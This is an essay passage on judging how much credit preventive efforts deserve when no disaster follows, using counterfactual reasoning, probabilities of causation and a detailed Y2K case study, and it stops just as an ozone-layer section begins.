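# Assigning credit for catastrophes that did not happen

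## What a quiet outcome can and cannot show

Governments, companies and scientists spend large sums to prevent disasters that then do not happen. Engineers build flood walls, health agencies buy vaccines against epidemics that may never arrive, and in the late 1990s programmers rewrote old software so that it would not fail when the year 2000 began. When no disaster follows, people disagree about whether the spending made any difference. Some conclude that the danger was exaggerated, while others credit the people who did the work. People now disagree in a similar way about AI models, which developers test and restrict for fear of catastrophes that have not occurred. The disagreement matters because nobody can reward prevention sensibly without some idea of what it prevented.

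Preventive effort is work to make a possible disaster less likely or less severe. When no disaster follows, there are four possible explanations, and the outcome alone cannot show which is correct. There may have been no danger, because the thing people feared did not exist or could never have done serious harm. The danger may have been real and the world lucky, as when a storm turns out to sea. Another safeguard may have been in place that would have stopped the disaster without this effort. Or the effort itself may have prevented the disaster.

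### Counterfactuals, baselines and risk reduction

Crediting a preventive effort means making a claim about how things would have gone without it. Philosophers call such a claim a counterfactual. In *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Collins gives the example of a girl, Suzy, who throws a rock at a bottle. If she had not thrown it, the bottle would not have shattered. He finds the link between counterfactuals and causes in David Hume, who wrote of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In the study of prevention, the counterfactual is what would have happened without the effort.

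Nobody can observe what would have happened without an event, so evaluators have to construct it. On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, they consider the possible situation that most resembles the actual one except that the event did not happen. Situations can resemble each other in many respects, and Collins notes that context often settles which respects count. Without a government's programme to repair old software, for example, every firm might have done nothing, but it is more plausible that some would have repaired their machines unprompted and the others once the machines broke.

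An evaluator has to name a baseline, the alternative to compare the effort with, such as doing nothing or repairing things only after they fail. The same programme can look indispensable against one baseline and nearly useless against another, so two people who disagree about whether it was worthwhile may have different baselines in mind.

Once the baseline is fixed, the credit due to an effort is its risk reduction:

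risk reduction = probability of disaster without the effort − probability of disaster with the effort

In all the cases that follow, credit is the reduction in the probability of disaster, and it does not depend on the outcome. A crew that cuts the risk of a dam failure from 20% to 2% earns 18 percentage points of credit, whether or not the dam then holds. This measure treats disaster as all or nothing, so for work that makes disasters milder but no less likely, credit is the reduction in expected losses.

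### The preparedness paradox and its opposite

People tend to judge a danger by the damage they saw, so successful prevention tends to make the danger look as if it had never been serious. This is called the preparedness paradox. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh cited the lack of public discussion about the ozone hole and acid rain to suggest that neither had ever been worth worrying about, but by then people had done a great deal to curb both.

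The phrase is older than this meaning. General Omar Bradley used it in 1949, in congressional hearings on a toll crossing of San Francisco Bay, for the dilemma that the army must be ready but readiness can cost enough to bankrupt the country. In 2014 Aino Ruggiero and Marita Vos applied it to terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, where the public has to learn how to act but is little trusted to do so. The consultancy Roland Berger used it in 2017 to describe aerospace and defence executives, who felt well prepared for geopolitical changes they could not influence but unprepared for changes in technology, which they could influence more. The present meaning became common during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people questioned the measures against the virus because the spread experts had forecast did not happen.

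Some commentators at the time called the preparedness paradox the "prevention paradox", but that term refers to a different idea. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox in 1981: most cases of a disease arise among the many people at low or moderate risk, because few people are at high risk. The preparedness paradox is closer to the self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that prevents what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its people mend their ways, and the city survives. The preparedness paradox would arise if people in Nineveh later concluded that the city had never been in danger.

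The opposite error is to count every quiet outcome as a success. Agencies, contractors and campaigners who warned of a disaster have an interest in saying that their work averted it. A quiet outcome is consistent with that claim, but also with their work having had no effect. If a danger has a 20% chance of ending in disaster and the measures against it are useless, the outcome will still be quiet 80% of the time.

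### A worked example

Suppose an alarmist gives some danger a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, she puts the chance of disaster at 40% without the prevention effort and 4% with it. If it is not real, there is no disaster either way. Her overall estimate of the risk is then 20% without the effort (half of 40%) and 2% with it (half of 4%), a reduction of 18 percentage points.

Suppose people work to prevent a catastrophe and it does not happen. To judge whether the danger was real, an observer can imagine 100 cases in which people make the same effort. In 50 of them there is no danger. In the other 50 the danger is real, and 2 of these end in disaster despite the effort. The observer's case is one of the 98 that end quietly, and in 48 of those the danger was real.

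Of the 98 quiet cases, 50 (about 51%) involved no danger. In another 30 (about 31%), the danger was real, but luck or other protection would have prevented disaster anyway, because without the effort a real danger brings disaster in only 20 cases out of 50. The effort prevented disaster in the remaining 18 (about 18%). So even someone who took the danger seriously, and who thinks the effort removed nine tenths of the risk, should put the chance that it averted a disaster at less than one in five.

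Dividing the 31% between luck and other protection takes more information. Suppose the alarmist also believes that a real danger would cause disaster 80% of the time without any protection, and that existing safeguards halve this to 40%. Then 10 of the 30 cases are due to luck and 20 to other protection. She can also use the 80% figure to calculate another baseline, the overall risk without any protection, which is 40%. The safeguards and the effort together reduce that risk by 38 points, of which 18 are what the effort adds to the existing safeguards.

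### If the effort can also cause the disaster

The 18% figure depends on the assumption that the effort never causes the disaster it aims to prevent. This assumption is often safe enough, but it is less safe for, say, a laboratory that grows a dangerous virus to prepare a vaccine, since the virus may escape.

The computer scientists Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, worked out what one can still conclude without the assumption. Their "probability of necessity" is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did occur. With the effort as the cause and quiet as the outcome, this is the effort's share in the example. It has a lower and an upper limit:

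lower limit = (probability of quiet with the effort − probability of quiet without it) ÷ probability of quiet with the effort = (0.98 − 0.80) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 18.4%

upper limit = probability of disaster without the effort ÷ probability of quiet with the effort = 0.20 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 20.4%

(If the upper formula gives more than 100%, the limit is 100%.)

Of the 100 cases, 20 end in disaster without the effort and 2 with it. If the effort never causes a disaster, those 2 must be among the original 20, and it prevented the other 18. Without that assumption, the effort might have prevented all 20 and caused 2 new disasters in cases that would otherwise have stayed quiet. It would then deserve credit for 20 of the 98 quiet outcomes. The true number is from 18 to 20, and Tian and Pearl show that nobody can narrow that range without adding assumptions.

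The range here is narrow because disasters are so rare once people have made the effort. A weaker effort gives a wider range. If it cut the overall risk only from 20% to 15%, the probability that it prevented a disaster, given a quiet outcome, would lie anywhere between about 6% and 24%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still starts from Tian and Pearl's limits, and tightens them for cases in which investigators know part of how cause and effect are connected.

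All of this assumes that the evaluator knows what the risk would have been without the effort. Records of who made an effort and how they fared do not establish that risk. Tian and Pearl find that, from such records alone, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 100%. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) makes a similar point about the probability that a cause decides the outcome in a randomly chosen case. The records set an upper limit on this probability, but its lower limit is zero.

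People who take precautions differ from people who do not. Those with the most to fear may prepare hardest, and then comparing the prepared with the unprepared will make preparation look worse than it is. Tian and Pearl's formulas above require that there be no such link, a condition they call exogeneity. Their example of how much this condition can matter is an invented lawsuit in which a plaintiff blames a drug for the death of a patient who had chosen to take it. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients on the drug died, against 14 of 1,000 without it. Going by the trial alone, the drug would have caused only 2 in 16 deaths among its users, or 12.5%.

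Outside the trial, where patients chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. Combined with the trial, and leaving sampling error aside, these records show that the drug caused both deaths among users, although on their own they look even better for the drug than the trial did. In the trial, 14 in 1,000 patients died without the drug, so 28 of these 2,000 would have died if none had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the 2 users who died would have lived without the drug. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers. Still, neither set of records gives the answer without the other, and evaluators of prevention usually have only records of people who chose for themselves.

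The same paper warns about the standard of proof. It notes that courts have often held a defendant responsible for a harm if exposure more than doubled its probability, since the exposure then more likely than not caused the harm. Applied to prevention, this test would require the effort to more than double the probability of quiet, which is impossible unless disaster was more likely than not to begin with. In the alarmist's example, the effort raised the probability of quiet from 80% to 98%, far less than double. Under the courts' test, nobody could ever earn credit for preventing an improbable catastrophe. Risk reduction avoids this problem because it gives partial credit.

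### Why the outcome does not settle the argument

Now add a sceptic, who gives the danger only a 5% chance of being real. He agrees with the alarmist about everything else.

| | Alarmist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the danger is real | 50% | 5% |
| Risk without the effort | 20% | 2% |
| Risk with the effort | 2% | 0.2% |
| Risk reduction | 18 points | 1.8 points |
| Probability of quiet with the effort | 98% | 99.8% |
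| Share of no danger after quiet | 51% | 95% |
| Share of luck or other protection after quiet | 31% | 3% |
| Share of the effort after quiet | 18% | 1.8% |

The alarmist and the sceptic differ tenfold over how much credit the effort deserves. But both expected a quiet outcome, she with a probability of 98% and he with 99.8%, so seeing one is only weak evidence for his view. An observer who began at even odds would afterwards favour the sceptic by about 50.5% to 49.5%. For the odds to reach ten to one in his favour, about 127 unrelated dangers would all have to pass without disaster, assuming the two held these same views on each. A single disaster would move the odds tenfold towards the alarmist.

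The two agree that in a place that made no effort and suffered the disaster, the effort would have had a 90% probability of averting it. (Tian and Pearl call this the probability of sufficiency.) They disagree only about whether the danger was real. If later research established that it was, both would credit the effort with lowering the probability of disaster by 36 percentage points, from 40% to 4%. If research established that there had been no danger, both would give the effort no credit.

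A quiet outcome is stronger evidence against the danger when nobody made the effort. In 100 such cases, the alarmist expected 20 disasters. Of the 80 quiet cases, 30 involve a real danger, so after a quiet outcome she should lower her estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 50% to 37.5%. Where people did make the effort, 48 of the 98 quiet cases involve a real danger, so her estimate falls only to 49%.

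The gap grows as cases accumulate. Suppose five places face the same danger without making the effort, each place's luck is independent of the others', and all five stay quiet. The alarmist should then lower her estimate to about 7%. If all five had made the effort and stayed quiet, her estimate should be about 45%. On these figures, the preparedness paradox is the mistake of treating five protected places as if they had been unprotected, and so arriving at 7% instead of 45%. The philosopher Maarten Boudry pointed out an awkward consequence in the first spring of the COVID-19 pandemic, when he wrote that the better people managed to contain the virus, the less they would learn from it.

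Evaluators therefore need evidence, beyond the outcome itself, of whether the danger was real or what it would have done unopposed. They can look at places that prepared less, simulate the world without the effort, study near misses, or see what happens when people give up a protection they had.

### The fielder and the wall

Such evidence may establish that a danger was real, but the credit may still be in dispute if something else would have stopped the disaster anyway. Philosophers call this the problem of preemptive prevention. The standard example comes from Michael McDermott, and *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004) discusses it at length. A fielder catches a ball that was heading toward a high, sturdy wall with a window behind it. Did the fielder keep the window from breaking?

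One can argue that the fielder prevented the breakage. He and the wall prevented it between them, and the wall played no part because the ball never reached it. Ned Hall reasons in the same way about a bomber with two fighter escorts. One escort shoots down an attacking interceptor, and the other would have done so if the first had failed. Hall argues that if the first pilot's shot would count as a cause of the bomber's success when he was the only escort, it must still count when a second pilot is present but does nothing.

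One can equally argue that the fielder did not save the window, because it was safe behind its wall whatever he did. The answer depends largely on how the case is described. Someone who thinks of the window and the wall together, as a protected window, will think the fielder had nothing to prevent.

A backup troubles people less when they judge ordinary causes. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle while her friend Billy stands ready to throw another, everyone agrees that she broke it, even though it would have shattered without her. Collins uses a case like this to show that "it would not have happened otherwise" is too simple a test of causation. Lewis's early solution was to trace a chain of events from Suzy's hand to the bottle, each depending on the one before. In cases of prevention, the chain soon breaks. The catch causes the ball to be absent from the space beyond the fielder's hand, but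 it is doubtful whether this absence helps protect the window.

Lewis thinks that we are "within our linguistic rights" in giving either verdict, depending on which possibilities we are willing to consider. The ball might have flown over the wall and dropped down behind it, or broken through it. People will say that the catch protected the window if they take these possibilities seriously, but not if they find them too far-fetched. Lewis credits the idea to Collins, who had proposed in an earlier paper that intuitions vary with how far-fetched it seems for the ball to get past the wall. This would also explain why many people give the first fielder more credit when a second fielder replaces the wall, since the second fielder might drop the ball.

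An evaluator can express the far-fetchedness as a probability and use it to calculate risk reduction. Suppose the ball is certain to break the window if nothing stops it, the fielder catches 95 balls in 100, and the wall stops 95 in 100 of those that get past him. The risk to the window is 5% with the wall alone and 0.25% with both, so the fielder reduces the risk by 4.75 percentage points. He would reduce it by more if the wall were weaker. This result falls between the two verdicts and moves towards one or the other as evidence about the wall comes in.

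By the same reasoning, adding the wall when the fielder is already there also reduces the risk by 4.75 points. Together, though, they reduce it from 100% to 0.25%, or by 99.75 points. The two separate credits add up to only 9.5 points, less than a tenth of that. The 4.75-point figure is the right one for deciding whether to post a fielder in front of an existing wall, but it greatly understates the danger if someone sends the fielder home and then, seeing the window still whole, takes down the wall too.

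## The year 2000 computer problem and those who prepared less

In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers before 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong when the date came. The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is a useful case because preparation varied so much. American and British organisations worked on it for years, while many in Italy and Eastern Europe started late or did little, yet both groups had mostly minor faults. Sceptics concluded that the danger had been small, and that most owners could have waited and repaired whatever broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". Those who had done the work replied that it had also protected those who did less.

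### The fault and its repair

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so that 1998 became 98. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains why this stops working at the end of a century. A program that sorts dates will put 00 before 99, and one that subtracts years to find an age will calculate that someone born in 1965 is minus 65 years old in 2000. In 1992 Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old American, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a computer held her birth year as 88. Programs that handled future dates, such as the expiry dates of bank cards, began to fail well before 2000.

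Thomas, a software engineer who led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte in the 1990s, lists several related faults. The clocks in many personal computers reset to 1980 when the century changed, and one make of start-up software rejected any date after 1999. Some programmers knew that century years are usually not leap years but forgot that every fourth one is, so their software omitted 29 February 2000.

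Companies fixed the problem in three main ways. With date expansion, programmers rewrote programs, files and databases to hold four-digit years. This was the cleanest solution but also the most expensive, since every system that exchanged dates with the repaired one had to change too. Windowing left two digits in the data and had the program work out the century, for example by reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It was cheaper, but connected systems had to use the same window, and the repair stops working when dates run past the window's end. Many companies preferred to buy new systems, but they often added features, fell behind schedule and cut the testing short.

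Nobody knows what all this cost. Thomas puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that the evidence for this range is poor. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) attributes the $500 billion figure to a journalist at *Newsweek*. For the United States alone, the Commerce Department estimated about $100 billion, the market research firm IDC $134 billion, and its competitor Gartner $150 billion to $225 billion. Many organisations had estimated their own costs by counting lines of code and allowing a dollar for each. The totals also include new equipment that firms would have bought a few years later anyway.

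In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) writes that the official Australian cost figure of A$12 billion seems too high. He notes that the federal government prepared more systematically than the rest of the country, yet put the cost of its own programme at only A$544 million.

### Tests with the clocks turned forward

Some of the best evidence that the fault was real comes from tests in which people set their clocks forward. In mid-1997 the carmaker Chrysler turned the clocks at its Sterling Heights assembly plant to 31 December 1999. The security system then let nobody in or out, and the time clocks stopped working, so the company could not have paid its staff. Thomas also reports that a Swedish utility tried this at a nuclear reactor in mid-1998, and that the computers could not process the new date and shut the reactor down. He found this story on a website that collected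 Y2K incidents, so it is weaker evidence. If true, it shows that the fault could shut down a reactor, but not that it could cause a nuclear accident. Quiggin points out that engineers normally design critical equipment to fail into its safest state, as level-crossing gates do when they drop shut in a power cut.

The food company Kraft tested far more systematically. It examined 832 programmable controllers, the small industrial computers that run production lines, and found that about 83 used dates. About three of those (4%) had a date fault, or fewer than one in 250 of the total. But Kraft classed every controller as critical, because it could not sell food that might be undercooked and would have had to stop any line it could not monitor. It also could not have known which controllers were faulty without checking them all.

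Controllers like Kraft's belong to a larger class of embedded systems, computers built into other equipment such as lifts, pumps and power stations. The worst forecasts depended on them, since nobody could inspect them all and many could not have been repaired without scrapping the equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2-3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, analysis of test results had lowered the prediction to 0.001%. A British government brochure had put the number of embedded systems in the world at about 7 billion in 1996. If the failure rates applied to all of them, the expected number of failures fell from at least 140 million to about 70,000.

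Even those 70,000 would not all have mattered. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded, concluded that "failure" in embedded equipment often meant wrong information for managers, not a loss of service. Embedded chips therefore caused little trouble largely because they had posed little danger. But the Center believed that much financial and business software would have stopped working altogether without repairs.

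### Failures that got through

Probably the most serious recorded Y2K failure occurred at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield. A laboratory there used a program its staff had written in 1988 to estimate each pregnant woman's risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. The estimate depends heavily on the mother's age, which the program calculated wrongly from January 2000. According to Chozos's thesis *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, which is based on the official inquiry, the laboratory reported 158 high-risk pregnancies as low-risk, so doctors did not offer these women further tests at the usual time. Two of the women had late abortions after the error was discovered. Chozos counts two births of children with Down's syndrome, while The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, a news report on the same inquiry, gives four.

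The laboratory had tested this program for Y2K faults. Within two weeks of the new year, a nurse at another hospital noticed that too few high-risk results were coming back. She then found an older woman in the low-risk group, although the program should have classed every woman over 35 as high-risk. She telephoned the laboratory several times, but the person who had run the Y2K tests told a colleague that there was no problem, and nobody logged the complaint. In the spring a midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern. In May a technician corrected two wrong birth dates and saw that the calculated risk did not change. When one of the program's original developers looked at it, he found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes.

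Both sides can cite this case. The repair was as quick as advocates of fix on failure could want. But it came almost five months late, because a wrong risk estimate looks just like a right one, and waiting for a failure only works if somebody notices it. The preparations also did some harm, because the staff trusted a system they believed they had checked.

Other reported failures look less serious on inspection. Thomas's list of incidents includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but his source is a wire story that has since disappeared from the web. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *All Nuclear Facilities in the United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000) announced that all 103 operating American plants had passed the date change. Officials reported faults at seven or more of them, but EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly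 Through Y2K* describes these as minor problems in support systems, most of which operators fixed by restarting a computer. According to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000), the Japanese authorities confirmed six small faults at nuclear plants, none of which affected safety. The Senate committee lists two Spanish plants that had problems with non-critical computers.

These reports add up to 15 faults, which someone may have misreported as 15 shutdowns. The most serious report the Senate committee heard was that a system failure had cut a Ukrainian nuclear plant's output by 45%. The committee could not verify every incident on its list or be certain that Y2K had caused each one.

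In a few cases the preventive effort itself caused failures. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. An Australian utility could no longer bill its customers accurately, ran out of money and needed a rescue from the state government. Thomas, an expert witness in the court case that followed, cites it as an example of a hastily or badly installed replacement system. The earlier assumption that an effort never causes the harm it aims to prevent therefore does not quite hold for Y2K.

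### Italy, Eastern Europe and the small firms

Quiggin argued before the date that Y2K would cause little trouble, and he regards the experience of less prepared places as the best evidence that he was right. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and later that year its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems. According to Quiggin, countries in Eastern Europe and the developing world ignored the problem almost entirely. In November 1999 a British body, Taskforce 2000, told travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to bring home embassy staff from some unprepared countries. When the date changed, computers in those countries worked about as well as anywhere else. Small businesses and schools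 that had done nothing also reopened in January with few problems.

Quiggin adds an argument that people could have made in advance. Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would come during 1999, as accounting years and forward-looking programs reached 2000, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system was known to have failed in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That inference is a little too strong, because if critical failures were independent and occurred at an average rate of three a year, about one year in twenty would pass without any. The absence of known critical failures in 1999 was therefore compatible with an expected five or six in 2000, but hardly with a general collapse.

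Defenders of the spending replied first that the laggards had done more than outsiders realised. The Senate committee found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and thought it had underestimated the repairs made in the last two months of 1999. Many countries and organisations had set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem at little cost. Others switched to manual operation over the new year or kept extra staff to deal with faults.

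The Cooperation Center also denied that spending had been as unequal as critics believed. It had no count of each country's computers, so it divided national spending by the number of telephone lines, as a rough substitute:

| | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines in 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
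| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

On these figures, Italy spent a substantial amount, half as much per line as the United States. But the figures cover only 1999, and the Americans had started work years earlier. The Commerce Department's total of $100 billion works out to about $580 per line for the United States. Italy started late and probably spent little before 1999, so the true gap may have been closer to six to one than two to one. Across the 50 countries compared, the index ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center attributed the differences to later starts, less visible costs and less dependence on computers. It had an interest in the answer because it had coordinated the effort whose value was in question.

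Under-reporting may also explain the calm abroad. Companies and governments had no reason to publicise their faults. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. The committee's list, which it had not fully checked, includes system malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France and computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain. In Italy, courthouse systems failed in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari lost its data for 1999.

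The unprepared did have failures. But under-reporting can hide only failures that owners repair quickly and quietly, and waiting was a reasonable policy for those. American officials wrote that small firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. Quiggin took this as an admission that fixing systems only after they failed had worked for most small firms.

### Spillover

The most important reply is that those who prepared also protected those who did not, a benefit called spillover. Thomas describes how this happened. Large customers pressed their suppliers to correct software and equipment, and the corrected products then went to everyone. Early starters also paid for the development of better tools. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and forecasters expected more than $4 by 1998 because programmers were scarce. Instead, automated tools brought the cost down to a few cents.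 Latecomers could also skip much of the testing because others had already found which kinds of equipment were at risk.

A plant that had not repaired its software could sometimes avoid damage if it heard about a failure elsewhere. On 31 December 1996, an aluminium plant's control system shut down because its software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year, and the shutdown damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard the news in time, overrode the system by hand and saved millions of dollars. The fault concerned leap years rather than the year 2000.

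Spillover can distort a comparison between firms that checked their own systems and firms that did not. Suppose each firm would have a 30% chance of serious failure if nobody repaired anything. Suppliers then correct their products for all customers, which cuts every firm's risk to 3%, and firms that also check their own systems cut theirs to 1%. The comparison finds a benefit of 2 percentage points, although the two kinds of repair together lowered the risk for firms that checked by 29 points. It would find the same 2 points if the suppliers' work had been useless and the risk had been 3% all along. The comparison can therefore measure what a firm gained from its own checks, but not the original risk.

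Quiggin has two answers to the spillover argument. First, if safety depended on checking huge numbers of individual devices, as the standard account held, then work done in America could not have made the devices in Italy safe. Second, if spillover did protect Italy, perhaps Australia should have copied the Italians and saved its money. The first answer is convincing for embedded systems, but less so for packaged software, where a supplier's correction reaches every customer. The second is good advice for one medium-sized country, but if every country had followed it, none would have done the work that protected the others.

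He also rejects the argument that the laggards were safe because they had fewer computers. He writes that this may be true of very poor countries but is "absurd" for a country like Italy, where computers were everywhere. The standard account also implies that less advanced users should have suffered most, because they relied on the oldest machines and programs. This argument is stronger against the more alarming versions of the story than against the Cooperation Center's version, in which a few kinds of system carried most of the risk and the latecomers learned which ones to repair.

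### A survey finished before the date

Most judgements of Y2K were made after the event, when the outcome was known. An exception is *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson 1999), which the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson dated 11 December 1999. Fear of disorder from Y2K had been one of his reasons for buying a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well in 1996. But he had also seen British companies such as BT and Unilever spend nine-figure sums while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing, and he wrote that "they could not both be right".

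In July 1998 Anderson gave Cambridge University his estimates of what Y2K might do to the country:

- 5% for serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than two days or a failure of the banking system
- 15% for lesser but still significant disruption, such as the loss of local utilities in some areas
- 60% for indirect disruption from business failures overseas
- 20% for no measurable damage to the economy

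The university then listed its systems and checked them. Its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges between them treated patients, ran particle accelerators and let rooms, so they were a good sample of small and medium-sized organisations. Most systems were fine. Most of the faulty ones, largely personal computers, only needed someone to reset the date in January. Some had faults that did not matter to their users, such as a heart monitor that would print the wrong date on a tape that doctors read straight away. Researchers had built a few instruments themselves and could repair them when they liked. Some expensive equipment, including scanners, would have failed without a software patch, which the manufacturers had supplied. A small group of systems, including radiation counters, intruder alarms and building entry controls, could not be repaired and had to be replaced.

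Anderson concluded that none of the faults found so far would have seriously affected the university's business, even if it had ignored them until January. For example, if an electronic entry system fails, a locksmith can fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. He thought most of the university's effort had been wasted, and that the average small business owner, who was doing nothing, was behaving rationally.

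He had another reason to think that firms could cope. An IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in the early 1990s destroyed the systems of hundreds of London firms, and there were no reports of any going out of business, although companies that sold backup computers had claimed for years that the average firm could not survive long without its machines.

Much of this paper's value comes from its date, which rules out hindsight. Anderson still thought that a well-known company might collapse, that air travel might be "mildly chaotic" for a few months and that some industrial plants abroad would fail badly. In July 1998 he had put the chance of something like the eventual outcome at only one in five.

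His claim that Cambridge would have been little worse off if it had done nothing also needs care. Patches had rescued the most expensive equipment, and he suspected that manufacturers supplied them for fear of lawsuits. Cambridge might have received the patches without much effort, but only because the manufacturers had done the work. The survey is therefore good evidence that a typical organisation gained little from its own checks, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if no supplier had repaired anything.

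### Doing nothing and fixing on failure

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Compared with never repairing anything, the effort prevented enormous damage, since errors in payrolls, bank accounts and insurance policies would have stayed uncorrected. But nobody would have left a broken payroll alone. Compared with fix on failure, the effort deserves credit only for preventing harm between a failure and its repair, and for cases where a quick repair was impossible.

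For an ordinary office system that harm was small. A manager who finds the year 1900 on an invoice can correct it by hand and call a programmer. Quiggin made an exception for critical systems that must run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer, which he would have repaired vigorously in advance. A programmer who had worked on laboratory software in the late 1990s made a similar point in a comment on *Y2K*, a later essay by Quiggin. Medical samples are perishable, so when all the instruments of one kind fail together, staff must urgently clear a backlog, and patients may suffer in the meantime.

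Fix on failure was least workable for large financial systems, because repairing them could take years. In 1986 Anderson worked at a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. The bank later spent a huge amount of money correcting it, and had to remove most of its own modifications before it could install the supplier's repaired version. It could hardly have kept its branches open if it had waited until January 2000 to start that work.

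Fix on failure also requires enough people to do the fixing. Thomas stresses that Y2K differed from ordinary software errors because it could break many systems at once. Quiggin expected the failures to be spread over time, since different programs reach a new year at different times, and the experience of 1999 supports him. But the programmers available in January 2000 had few faults to fix, partly because they or others had already repaired so much. We therefore don't know how well they would have coped with all the original faults.

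The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin grants that for programmers at large organisations with critical systems, Y2K "was a big deal and the remediation effort was a success". He objects to giving everything else the same treatment, even the microwave ovens at a government body on whose board he sat. The Cooperation Center praised the policy of repairing critical infrastructure first and leaving lesser problems for later.

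Repairing critical financial systems probably deserves substantial credit by the measure used here, even compared with fix on failure. Ordinary systems posed little risk of disaster, so the credit for repairing them comes from avoiding many small losses, which may often have been worth less than the repairs cost. Estimating the credit in either case would require knowing how many systems of each kind there were and what their repairs cost, and no one seems to have collected those numbers.

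### Who risked blame

Quiggin argues that sensible organisations spent more than they needed to because of who would have been blamed if something went wrong. A manager who argued for fix on failure stood to gain little if it saved money. If anything then broke, and people could connect it with Y2K, rightly or wrongly, they would hold that manager responsible. A manager who argued for full repair ran almost no risk, because people would take a quiet new year as proof of success. Society as a whole would have gained from more scepticism, but the sceptics would have taken most of the blame if they were wrong.

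The risk of being sued added to the pressure to make repairs. Quiggin writes that American juries had been hard on organisations that knowingly ignored a small risk, and almost anyone could understand the fault in a two-digit date. A firm whose systems failed after it skipped repairs would almost certainly have lost in court, while nobody sued a firm for spending too much. He thinks this helps explain why the large programmes were concentrated in English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits matter more and ideas spread quickly between them.

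These incentives explain how people could have overspent, but they are not evidence that people did, since they would also have produced full repairs if the danger had been as great as people feared. Caution was not always rewarded, either. Anderson's manager at the bank warned in 1986 that the new software would begin to fail in 1999. The response was "vitriolic", because the board had already approved the system, and the manager resigned in February 1987. Raising the alarm was risky while the deadline was far away, and joining in became safer than objecting only once the danger was common knowledge.

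Quiggin recommends giving someone the official job of arguing against a consensus, like the "devil's advocate" whom the Catholic Church once appointed to make the case against candidates for sainthood. He also wants governments to evaluate preventive programmes afterwards. Australia's official report on its A$12 billion effort was 17 pages long and did not try to weigh costs against benefits.

### What people remember

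In a December 2024 interview for KSJD's *Y2K*, the historian Zachary Loeb of Purdue University distinguished what experts were saying from what the public imagined. People remember *The Simpsons*, in which planes fell from the sky and household appliances attacked their owners. But by the start of 1999, Loeb said, the specialists and officials working on the problem expected only minor disruption. Many of them spent New Year's Eve at their desks to deal with faults at once, so fix on failure was part of the preparation. Loeb also described the preparedness paradox, though not by name, when he said that people often remember a crisis that others dealt with "as being a joke".

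His account fits what American officials expected at home better than what they expected abroad. The travel warnings of November 1999 were official or nearly so, and the Senate committee was openly surprised by how well other countries did. The experts were more accurate about systems they had worked on than those they knew only from a distance. The Cooperation Center also found that national coordinators nearly always predicted their own country's outcome better than outsiders did.

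Few people have tried to settle the question since. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, found little discussion of whether the spending had been justified, and the usual answer was that it had been worth it to be on the safe side. They thought it odd that corporations and governments that routinely opposed precautionary measures on global warming had accepted this reasoning for computers. A study of the US Air Force's preparations, published by the National Academies Press, also found surprisingly little analysis after 1 January 2000. It suggested that this may have been because so little went wrong that many people concluded there was nothing to study.

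## The ozone layer and the simulated world without regulation

All countries share one ozone layer, so nobody can compare protected countries with unprotected ones, as people later did with Y2K. Scientists have instead simulated what would have happened if manufacturers had kept increasing production of the chemicals that destroy ozone. In the best-known of these "world avoided" simulations, two thirds of the world's ozone is gone by 2065.

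People usually credit the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted the chemicals, with preventing this. Every country has since ratified it, and according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The simulations are good evidence that the danger was real, but much weaker evidence of the treaty's effect, because they cannot show how much of the chemicals people would have produced without it.

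### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

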